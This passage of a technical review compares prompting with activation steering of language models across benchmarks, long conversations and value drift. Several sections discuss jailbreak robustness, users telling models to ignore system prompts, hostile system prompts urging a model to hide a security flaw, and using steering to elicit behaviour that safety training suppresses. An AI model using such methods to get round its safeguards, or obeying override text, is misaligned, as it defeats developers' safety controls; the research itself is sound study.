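The models already sorted objects by kind without being asked, so the prompt added little. Prompting beat steering mostly because steering made the models less like people than they were before. When the prompt named size as the dimension, one model's map of the objects moved closer to the human one, another's stayed the same, and the third's moved further away. Prompting was still the most accurate method for size. So a prompt can get right answers from a model without making it organise the objects as people do. This is a problem for people who use the model to simulate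 human judgement, but probably not for anyone else.

### Behaviours and model sizes that remain untested

The largest models in these comparisons have 70 billion weights, and most have fewer than 15 billion. *AxBench* and the summaries study both suggest that prompting improves more with model size than steering does, which would favour prompting on the much larger models that people use. But Sprejer and colleagues and Braun and colleagues both found that steering also does less damage to larger models. Extending either trend to models ten or more times larger is guesswork. Braun and colleagues also point out that all their models are dense, meaning that every weight takes part in processing every token, which isn't true of many large models.

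The behaviours are mostly topics, moods, personality traits and writing styles. The exam study included scepticism among its 14 behaviours, but the unprompted answers already scored between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5 for it, and the study had no user for the model to disagree with. The sycophancy studies described at the beginning come closer to a real test, though most measured a choice between fixed answers. Reasoning strategies have been studied even less. Xu and colleagues built a set of goals for reasoning patterns, but kept it separate from their main benchmark.

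Nearly all steering tests also use a single question and answer, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The answers are short too, at most 128 tokens in *AxBench* and 300 in the summaries study. Long conversations might suit steering better, because the vector acts on every new token while the system prompt gets further away, or worse, because any sentence that steering damages becomes part of the text the model continues from.

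None of these studies describes tuning its prompts the way steering strengths were tuned. Where steering matched or outperformed prompting, the easiest next experiment would be to try a few more prompts.

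## How prompts act on activations, and steering that imitates them

A prompt changes a model's activations too, although nobody edits them directly. This makes it possible to compare prompting and steering inside the model as well as in the text. Heyman and Vandeputte measure the change that an instruction makes in four steps:

1. Give the model a question with the instruction and save its response.
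2. Run the model over the question, the instruction and the response, and record the activation of each response token.
3. Run it over the question and the same response without the instruction, and record the activations again.
4. Subtract the activations without the instruction from those with it.

The response has to be the same in the runs with and without the instruction, because otherwise the difference in activations would partly reflect different words. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the instruction changes one token's activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the difference is (2, 0). If it changes the next token's activation from (2, 5) to (2.1, 5), the difference is only (0.1, 0).

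### Strong changes at a few tokens

When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly changed the activations of some response tokens and barely changed those of others. The changes were largest at sentence markers and at what they call "branching points", where the response could become more or less sycophantic. They illustrate this with a few randomly chosen responses and report similar patterns for other traits and models.

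The changes were also uneven across layers. The experiment isolated one layer's contribution by giving it the prompted activations from the layer below but not the instruction. Some layers added almost nothing, except at the first few tokens of the question.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, which could explain why it damages text more than a prompt does. If a reply begins "You're", the next word could be "right" or "mistaken", and steering towards sycophancy can decide which. Halfway through a long word, the next token is almost fixed, so steering can do little except make a wrong token more likely. A vector strong enough to change the word after "You're" may be too strong in the middle of a word.

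This is still a conjecture, because the measurements show where a prompt changes activations but don't show what happens when a vector changes them elsewhere. A direct test would add the vector only at tokens that the prompt barely affects and check whether coherence falls.

### From a constant push to a token-specific one

Heyman and Vandeputte show that prompting would be equivalent to ordinary steering under two assumptions:

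- The instruction moves every token's activation along the same direction, v.
- It moves every token by the same distance.

If a prompt shifts activations in the same direction at every token but by different distances, the change at each token is c × v, where c varies by token. If the distance is also the same at every token, c is the constant α in the basic steering equation, h′ = h + αv.

The measurements contradict the assumption of equal distance. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore replace it with a weaker one, that a token's own activation before steering determines how far the instruction moves it. This is plausible because of how attention works. A token takes in information from the instruction according to how well its own activation matches the instruction's tokens. The new equation is

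h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and training sets the weights w, the constant b and the vector v. If w·h + b is 2.5 at some token, v is multiplied by 2.5 there, but if it is −1, the activation at that token doesn't change. The strength α still scales the whole intervention.

They call this method Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It can act at one layer or at all of them, with separate values of v, w and b for each layer. Training starts from responses that the model wrote with the instruction in its prompt. For personality traits, LLM judges first discard the failures, as described earlier. The model then processes the remaining responses with PSR in place of the instruction, and training adjusts PSR to minimise the mean squared difference between the resulting activations and the prompted ones. Alternatively,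 PSR can be trained only to make the prompted response more likely, without matching the activations.

PSR therefore learns from prompts that already work, and only from the responses where they succeed, so it can in principle do better than the average prompted response.

### How well the imitation works

The table shows trait scores, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, at the level of coherence that the prompt produces. All four steering methods were trained to match the activations that prompting produces.

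| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant push | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, token-specific push (PSR) | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant push | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, token-specific push (PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR scored higher than the prompt on all three models. Its lead on the two Llama models was about one point or less, which means little with 20 questions per trait, but its 12-point lead on Qwen is much more convincing.

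The results only partly support the idea that prompting works because its pushes are uneven. At a single layer, a token-specific push added 9 to 25 points. But steering at all layers with a constant push did almost as well as all-layer PSR on two models and better on the third. Most of the improvement over a simple vector came from training on prompted activations and steering at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant push to the right tokens, so the vector doesn't have to be selective. But they found constant steering at all layers easier to overdo.

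PSR also has an advantage in this comparison because the same judges selected its training responses and scored the final answers, so it could learn to produce answers they score highly. The prompts came from an automatic pipeline, and the paper doesn't describe a similar selection among them. A fairer test would use the same judges to choose the best of several prompts.

All-layer PSR scored 0.871 on *AxBench* with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with Gemma 2 9B. The published scores for prompting are 0.731 and 1.075. Heyman and Vandeputte break the scores down using their own prompting results, which are slightly lower than the published ones.

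| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| 2B, all layers, constant push | 1.016 | 1.281 | 1.022 | 0.783 |
| 2B, all-layer PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| 9B, all layers, constant push | 1.260 | 1.550 | 1.044 | 1.053 |
| 9B, all-layer PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

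PSR won because it expressed the concept more strongly. Its answers were less relevant to the question, especially on the smaller model, and slightly less fluent. Prompting is therefore no longer the clear winner on *AxBench*, but the result doesn't show which method is better at equal relevance, because a prompt that emphasised the concept more might also express it more strongly and make the answers less relevant.

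Token-specific pushes helped more here than on the personality traits. When applied at all layers, they improved relevance and the overall score on both models.

PSR did worse on IFEval's format instructions. The best version for this task was trained on the likelihood of the response rather than on activations.

| Instructions followed (%) | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
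| All 12 types: prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| All 12 types: PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Seven types without a number or phrase: prompt | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |
| Seven types without a number or phrase: PSR | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |

Five of the 12 types include a detail such as the number of sections. A single intervention for "use several sections" can't specify whether to write two or three, whereas a prompt can state the number. Without those types, PSR beat the prompt on three models but still lost on Gemma 2 9B, where its coherence was 82.6, compared with 93.9 for the prompt.

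For several instruction types, training barely brought PSR's activations closer to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction can't capture what the prompt does in those cases. PSR also covers only single instructions, as they note in their summary for the ICML conference, so developers can't yet use it to replace a full system prompt.

### RePS and HyperSteer

Other researchers have tried to close the gap with prompting without imitating its activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), the training method behind one of the vectors in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. The usual way to train a steering vector is to make answers that contain the concept more likely. RePS instead trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one with the concept and one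 without. With the vector added, training increases

β × (average log-probability per token of the answer with the concept) − (average log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. Training also removes the vector's direction from the activations and then rewards the opposite preference, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

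"Reference-free" means training doesn't keep the steered model close to the original one. BiPO, an earlier preference method, does keep them close, and it scored only about 0.2 on *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues argue that this restriction is a mistake when the target behaviour is something the original model would rarely do, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

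| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector, usual training | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beat the prompt in one setting and reached 58% to 83% of the prompt's score in the others. On the two largest models it reached 82% to 83%, about the same as in the better of the two 9B settings. This weakens the case that steering keeps falling further behind prompting as models grow, but the trend is only suggestive because the larger models were tested on fewer concepts and with longer answers.

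The preference training itself explains little of the result on the larger models, because the usual training did almost as well. Wu and colleagues did 168 tuning runs on those models for each combination of method and training objective, and varied the steering strength at random during training. Both steps helped every method, but the prompts had no comparable tuning.

Prompting again suppressed concepts better in all six settings (for example, 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model). The order reversed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In a test with 20 rules, suppression on the 27B model then scored 0.275 with a system prompt and 0.734 with RePS. Better instruction following makes a model easier to steer by prompt, but it also makes that prompt easier to override.

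*HyperSteer* (2025) keeps the convenience of a written instruction by using a second network to turn the instruction into a steering vector for the model. In the best version, this network also reads the model's activations on the user's question, so the same instruction can give different vectors for different questions. HyperSteer scored 0.742 and 1.091 on two *AxBench* sets, nearly the same as prompting, which scored 0.731 and 1.075.

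The second network needs training on many instructions before use. Anyone considering it should test it on behaviours outside that training data, because a prompt needs no such training.

### Can steering reproduce a prompt exactly?

Steering can imitate a prompt token inside a single attention head. The head's output is a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and we add a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute the same as one token with weight 4 and value (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) ÷ 4 = 5. Steering can therefore replace the prompt token by changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 5.

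Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector can match a prompt's effect whenever some change to the activation alters a token's attention weight without altering its value. The proof covers one attention head at one layer, with everything else held fixed. Even then, the match is exact for only some of the later tokens that attend to the steered token, because others weight the context differently. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with prompt length and the number of steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that prompting and steering are equivalent when the model generates text freely.

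A prompt acts only through the start of the context, so perhaps steering doesn't need to continue throughout the answer either. Zhu and Zhu steered only one to five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt, on four models and five tasks. This often kept much of the effect of continuous steering while reducing accuracy less on knowledge or mathematics questions. Prompts did well on sentiment and politeness, while steering was stronger on safety. They measured accuracy rather than coherence, so a separate test is needed to find out whether short steering also produces better prose.

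*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one set of activations. The space of possible activations is continuous, so nearly every point in it corresponds to no prompt, and adding a vector would produce a prompt's activations only by coincidence.

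Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model itself. Mishra and colleagues therefore write the distance between a steered and a prompted activation as a smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so an exact match has probability zero. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

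However, an exact match is a very strict standard. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations either, so even a rewording that leaves the answer unchanged fails this standard. The proof doesn't settle whether a prompt can come close to a match, or produce the same behaviour through different activations.

On three models with about one billion weights or fewer, a search algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The nearest tokens usually made up the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. This search considered only prompts of the original length. Longer prompts with up to 64 worked examples didn't bring the activations closer to the steered ones, although a long prefix may move activations for reasons unrelated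 to the behaviour.

Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest that steering can closely match a prompt's effect on activations when it is trained to do so. On Llama 3.2 3B prompted for sycophancy, all-layer PSR came closer to the prompted activations from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. Constant steering at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, though later layers partly corrected this.

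Researchers therefore can't assume that a prompt can produce the same behaviour as steering, and have to test whether one does. Even a successful prompt doesn't show that the model works internally as it does under steering.

### Two ways to shift a probability

Prompting and steering can still affect behaviour in similar ways even if the activations differ. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as ways of changing a model's "belief" that a concept applies, for example that it should answer as a narcissist would. In their account, steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence, while each example in the prompt adds evidence. The two effects add up:

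log-odds of the behaviour = b + kα + gNˢ

Here b is the starting point, α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and k, g and s are fitted to the data. The exponent s is below 1, so each extra example adds less than the one before. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%.

Suppose b = −6, g = 1 and s = 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −6 + 4 = −2, or a probability of about 12%. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability to 50%. Reaching 50% without steering would take 36 examples, so the vector has the same effect as 20 more examples.

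Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They fitted it on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others, and the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. They found similar results with Qwen and Gemma models.

This is strong evidence that examples and vectors can substitute for each other on such questions. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, since another mechanism could produce the same S-shaped curves. The prompts contained examples rather than written instructions, and the experiments didn't test coherence, since a yes-or-no answer can't become incoherent. The formula fails at large steering strengths, where damage to the text becomes a problem. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

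Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples in a prompt can't be the same mechanism if steering produces activations that no prompt can. Bigelow and colleagues' formula could still be right about behaviour even if the two methods work differently inside the model, because it predicts answers rather than activations.

Near the formula's threshold, a small increase in steering strength or a few more examples can change behaviour abruptly. A researcher who compares methods at only one strength or one number of examples may therefore miss most of a method's effect.

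### Errors that build up in long conversations

A model keeps a cache of the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for every new token. Keys help determine how much attention a token gets, and values are the information it passes on. When steering changes a token's activation, the layers above store altered keys and values, which every later token can read. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small changes can compound in this way until the model is oversteered. It proposes changing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, without steering the rest of the generation.

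*Improving Activation Steering*, a web page about a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, reports such a build-up on Qwen2.5 7B. With standard steering, coherence fell by an average of 18.6 over several turns, even where single answers looked good, while with prompting it stayed stable. A new method reduced the fall to 1.9. It extracts what the system prompt contributes through attention and adds that contribution more strongly at some tokens than at others, much as PSR does. It also raised trait expression at the tenth turn from 78.0% to 93.1%.

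A prompt's effect can also fade over a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B over 20 turns with five *AxBench* concepts. The table shows the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance subspaces | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| CAA | 36% | 10% |

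Replies with the system prompt stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept, while text produced with CAA became repetitive. The new steering method ended nine points ahead of the prompt, but five concepts are too few to show that it would usually do better. Repeating the instruction during the conversation is the obvious improvement to try before switching to steering.

The cache may not cause every such decline. A repetitive reply becomes part of the conversation, and a model may continue the pattern even if steering hasn't altered its cache. *VERS* separated the two effects within a single long answer. It added a vector against doubt at about 36 paragraph breaks, then processed the same text with and without the vector and compared the tokens between those breaks. The altered cache changed them very little. Steering also kept working up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell.

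That method steers far fewer tokens than standard steering, so its cache contains fewer altered entries. The same check would work for conversations. After each turn, a researcher can rebuild the cache from the text without steering, then resume steering. If coherence recovers, the stored activations were the problem; otherwise, the damage is probably in the text itself.

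## When a prompt is too weak, and adding steering to it

When a prompt fails, the text usually stays fluent, so a coherence score won't show the problem. Signs of failure include a behaviour score that is barely above the unprompted control or falls over a conversation, refusals, and behaviour that disappears when the user wants something else.

### Small models and suppressed behaviours

Small models often respond weakly to prompts. When Braun and colleagues prompted the smallest Llama to play down a topic in its summaries, the topic score fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. Steering at strength −1 lowered it to 0.10. Models without instruction training have the same problem at any size, because they haven't been trained to treat a prompt as a request.

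Training can also make a model resist a particular behaviour. A prompt encouraging toxic language raised the small Llama's toxicity score from 0.00 to 0.01. Steering alone raised it to 0.10 at strength 2, but damaged the text. On the three-billion-parameter Llama, moderate steering raised toxicity strongly only when Braun and colleagues also used the prompt.

Prompts can still produce some unwanted traits after safety training, though, as Heyman and Vandeputte's prompts for evil and sycophancy showed. A developer who needs a behaviour that safety training suppresses, perhaps to test a toxicity filter, should count refusals separately from weak attempts, since a clearer description of the behaviour may fix a weak attempt but probably won't fix a refusal.

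Steering doesn't always fix low adherence. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering did much worse than prompting at making models imitate public figures, which requires knowing about the person as well as copying their manner.

### Fading over a long conversation

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four LLM judges who could not see the persona prompt rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

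| What the student model received | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona prompt, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| A correction for the current lapse, up to five times | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when the extra messages could start to have an effect. Sending the reminder or the full prompt only when the ratings had drifted worked no better overall than sending it on a fixed schedule.

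The 87% probably overstates what targeted corrections can do. The model that wrote them received the student's ratings on each of the 18 items of the clinical scale, so it could tailor them to the same items the judges scored. A fairer test would score the conversations on a different scale.

The simpler messages may be more effective than they appear, because each one applied to a single reply and then disappeared from the context, while each rating covered two replies. On average, ratings rose by 0.8 points when the student had just received the full prompt again and fell by 5.2 points otherwise, though the second figure includes the early decline before any intervention. Sending the prompt five times instead of three helped only slightly, but nobody in this study tried sending it before every reply.

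*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) also describes personas fading into the model's default manner, and attributes this to recent text outweighing distant instructions. But the change isn't always gradual. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether long coding sessions change a model's default assistant manner, for example by making it claim a favourite programming language, and compared real sessions with meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 on a 0-to-3 scale, so length alone can't explain the change. It also tended to appear early and then persist.

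A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. The size of the drift is uncertain, because in a larger analysis of 57 sessions, five judges disagreed even about its direction. The usual manner also came from training, so a prompted behaviour may fade differently.

### Values that revert

The October 2026 study *Model vs. User* compared prompting and steering over ten-turn conversations. Each of its ten scenarios involves a choice between two respectable values, either self-direction and security or concern for others (universalism) and personal power. Without intervention, the three models tested tended to favour self-direction and universalism. The researchers prompted or steered the assistant towards one value while another model, playing the user, argued for the same value or its opposite.

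A linear probe on the assistant's activations measured values. The table covers conversations in which both sides pushed towards the value the model did not favour. Positive drift means the assistant moved back towards its own preference between the first and last turns.

| Model and target value | Drift: prompt / CAA | Coherence: prompt / CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, power | 1.15 / −0.13 | 92.7 / 84.8 |
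| Llama 3.1 70B, power | 0.94 / −0.44 | 92.7 / 91.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, power | 0.41 / −0.98 | 82.6 / 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, security | 1.25 / −0.48 | 92.8 / 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, security | 0.89 / −0.14 | 92.9 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, security | −0.09 / −0.06 | 78.5 / 25.0 |

The prompted models drifted back in five of the six cases, though their text stayed about as coherent as without a prompt. Llama 8B, prompted towards power, had returned to favouring universalism by the seventh turn. A steering vector (CAA) prevented this drift. The best evidence here for steering is Llama 70B, where the vector prevented drift for power with almost no loss of coherence.

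Steering for security made the two smaller models repeat themselves in loops, and probe readings from such text are weak evidence about values. On the Llama models, steering towards self-direction was harmless, but steering towards universalism lowered Llama 8B's coherence to about 24. A vector therefore needs a separate test in each direction.

Adaptive versions of both methods didn't solve the problem. Adaptive prompting, in which a judge checked for drift and sent corrective prompts, helped on power but did little on security. Adaptive steering reduced the steering strength when the activations already pointed the right way. On Llama 8B, this raised coherence for security from 28.5 to 74.1, still well below the 92.8 achieved with the prompt.

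The probe is only moderately accurate, and the researchers did not check it against human readings of the conversations. A developer who repeats the test should also have a judge score the replies.

### Conflict with other instructions

When the assistant and the user in *Model vs. User* pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favoured came out ahead in 39 of 48 cases. The paper concludes that the model's bias decides the outcome. A simpler explanation is that the two pushes roughly cancelled out, leaving the model near its starting point, where it favours that value by definition. Under either explanation, a prompt that works with a neutral user may fail with one who disagrees.

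Prompts also conflict with one another. The *PersonaFactory* style prompts, for example, made the model break the system prompt's limits more often. The new behaviour was already strong enough, so steering harder towards it would be the wrong fix.

### Is steering more robust?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that steering is more robust than prompting. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), selects the SAE features that differ most in strength and frequency between safe and unsafe answers, then combines them into a steering vector. Their main evidence comes from SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests wrapped in 48 kinds of jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

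| Model | No defence | Handwritten prompt | Generated prompt | CAA | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no instruction training | 62.3 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 70.4 | 78.7 | 75.6 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 68.7 | 70.8 |

Both kinds of steering beat both prompts on every model. This makes sense, since a jailbreak is text that competes with the defensive prompt, and a steering vector isn't text. The RePS experiment described earlier had the same result when users told a model to ignore its system prompt.

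Wang and colleagues also turned the prompts into vectors by subtracting the activation without the prompt from the activation with it. These vectors resisted significantly more attacks than the prompts they came from. This is a good control because each vector is derived from the same wording as the prompt it is compared with. But a vector can also have a stronger effect than its prompt, so the gain may come from strength rather than robustness.

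The claim about flexibility is weaker. With up to 16 examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma resisted between 58.8% and 83.4% of attacks. With steering at strengths from −10 to 10, it resisted between 16.6% and 100%. However, it also reached 100% at strengths below −8, where the vector should have made it less safe, because it was producing repetitive, harmless tokens that the safety score counted as a successful defence. Fluency fell sharply above a strength of 5, yet the paper recommends strengths of up to 6.

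So the result supports only the narrower claim that steering resisted these jailbreaks better than two fixed prompts did. The attacks target text defences, and an attacker who knew about the vector might get past it more often. The side-effect tests cover mathematics and general knowledge, so they wouldn't show whether the steered model also refuses harmless requests. On the mathematics test, STA lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma's accuracy from 75.7% to 71.7%, while the prompts lowered it by less than a percentage point.

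Wang and colleagues also object that prompts are sensitive to small changes in wording. Steering has a similar problem. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, small changes in layer or strength made the results of uniform steering sharply worse.

### Using a prompt and steering together

A developer can combine prompting and steering. Braun and colleagues did this on Gemma 12B and shifted the sentiment of summaries by about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift.

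The formula for log-odds in the previous section explains how this can happen. Suppose a behaviour has log-odds of −4 without intervention, which is a probability of about 2%, and that a prompt adds 3 to the log-odds and mild steering adds 2. Steering alone gives a probability of 12% and the prompt alone gives 27%, but together they give 73%. Reaching 73% by steering alone would take two and a half times the strength, and most of the damage to text comes from high strength.

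Adding steering to a prompt therefore helps most when the prompt alone brings the model close to the behaviour. If the prompt already works nearly every time, steering adds little benefit and can damage the output.

Braun and colleagues' chart doesn't show how much of the 0.5 came from the prompt, because it uses a neutral prompt at strength 0 and so has no data point for the sentiment prompt alone. Since prompting works better on larger models, the prompt may account for much of the 0.5. At the same strength, the combination could lower quality more than steering alone, especially above a strength of 1. The combination's advantage is that it can use a lower strength.

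Heyman and Vandeputte include every condition in their test of format instructions. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed, with coherence in brackets. The steering method is the single-layer version of Prompt Steering Replacement, trained on the likelihood of the prompted response.

| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 62.8 (89.1) | 89.8 (82.2) |
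| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 (88.6) | 54.9 (89.5) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.7 (87.6) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 (94.8) | 66.1 (95.5) | 93.1 (94.6) |

Combining the prompt with steering raised compliance by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone. The two methods complement each other here because the prompt supplies details that the vector can't, such as the number of sections. Coherence fell by 2.4 points on Phi-3-mini, by 6.0 on Mistral and hardly at all on Gemma 2 9B. Part of that drop may again come from the judge scoring the formats lower, since they appeared more often with both methods.

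When a prompt and steering are combined, the loss of coherence is roughly the sum of their separate losses. Phi-3-mini scored 92.4 for coherence with neither. The prompt alone lowered the score by 7.8 points and steering alone by 3.3, which predicts 81.3 for the combination. The actual score was 82.2. The same calculation comes within a point of the actual score on both Gemma models and within about three points on Mistral, so a developer can use it for a first estimate before running the combination.

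The coherence estimate can be too high for other kinds of steering. Combining the prompt with constant steering at every layer gave Phi-3-mini nearly the same compliance (89.3%), but coherence of only 75.2, seven points below the estimate. A vector that damages text by itself will still damage it when combined with a prompt. All-layer steering lowered Gemma 2 9B's coherence to 82.3 alone and 80.0 with the prompt.

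Sprejer and colleagues ran the combination with Auto Steer at its default strength, which was already destructive.

| | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour (out of 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour (out of 5) | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
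| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: correct answers | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

On the smaller model, combining the prompt with steering produced the behaviour most strongly but kept most of steering's damage to coherence. We would expect this from adding a prompt without reducing the steering strength. The result doesn't show what would have happened at half the strength.

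Adding the prompt also recovered some of the accuracy lost to steering. On the smaller model, accuracy with "educational" steering rose from 24.7% to 50.9% when the prompt asked for the same style. Perhaps the steered activations are less unusual for a model that has also read a matching instruction, but Sprejer and colleagues didn't test this. On the larger model, adding the prompt also weakened the behaviour, which the log-odds formula doesn't predict, so it is worth checking whether the effects of the two methods add up on the model in question.

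### Steering only the tokens that need it

Another way to limit the damage is to steer only some tokens. Braun and colleagues tried this on Gemma 4B by skipping any token whose activation already showed more of the target behaviour than the average positive training example. This improved the text but weakened the behaviour.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests selective steering against a hostile system prompt. In some scenarios, the prompt tells the model to hide a mistake, such as a security flaw it missed in a code review, and in others to be dismissive towards people in distress. The steering vector pushes the model the opposite way, towards honesty or compassion.

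The researchers train a classifier to separate the activations of good and bad responses. It supplies both a direction, *v*, and a threshold, *m*. At each token, they calculate *p*, the activation's position along the direction. One of their two selective methods reflects low positions across the threshold:

new activation = old activation + 2α(m − p) × v, if p is below m

If p is at or above m, the activation doesn't change. With a threshold of 0 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.2 moves to 0.2, and a token at 1 doesn't move. The other method moves every token below the threshold to the same target position.

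On Llama 3.3 70B, honesty scores ranged from about 62 to 77 out of 100 with coherence of 87 to 89, and compassion scores ranged from about 71 to 78 with coherence of 87 to 95. These ranges include uniform steering, which did about as well as selective steering on single answers. The researchers also chose settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, and their judge scored only fluency, structure and grammar. So the single-answer scores don't show that selective steering is more coherent.

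Its advantages appeared elsewhere:

- In ten-turn conversations with distressed users, coherence declined under uniform steering but not under selective steering. In five-turn honesty conversations, all the methods stayed coherent.
- Uniform steering led to the most repetition in both settings, and the reflection method to the least.
- Uniform steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. The reflection method preserved them best. Moving tokens to a fixed target did harm under honesty steering on Llama, because many ordinary tokens fell below the threshold.

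The study doesn't compare steering with a defensive prompt, such as a reminder to be honest placed after the hostile instructions. It shows that selective steering can overcome a bad system prompt, but not that steering is the only way to do so.

### Choosing what to do next

Rewriting the prompt is the first fix to try for nearly every failure, because it takes little effort and also works on closed models. The table is for developers who have already compared the prompt with an unprompted control in conversations as long as the real ones.

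| Measured failure | Try first | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour barely above the control | Describe the conduct, add examples, try a larger model | Add mild steering |
| Refusals | State the purpose and show an acceptable answer | Add mild steering if the use is legitimate |
| Behaviour fades over the conversation | Repeat the prompt or send specific corrections | Steer, and test whole conversations; otherwise finetune |
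| The model breaks other instructions | Rank the instructions and remove some | Finetune on examples of the conflict |
| Users or injected text override the prompt | State which instructions take priority | Steer selectively, or finetune |
| The behaviour depends on missing knowledge | Put the facts in the prompt | Use a more capable model |

To steer mildly, the developer keeps the best prompt and starts well below the steering strength that works without it, perhaps at a third of that strength, as on Gemma 12B. The developer should test four conditions (neither method, the prompt alone, steering alone, and both) and raise the strength in small steps. The combination is worth keeping only if it clearly beats the best prompt on new questions and stays within the coherence and accuracy limits set beforehand. If performance on ordinary tasks drops, the developer can try selective steering next.

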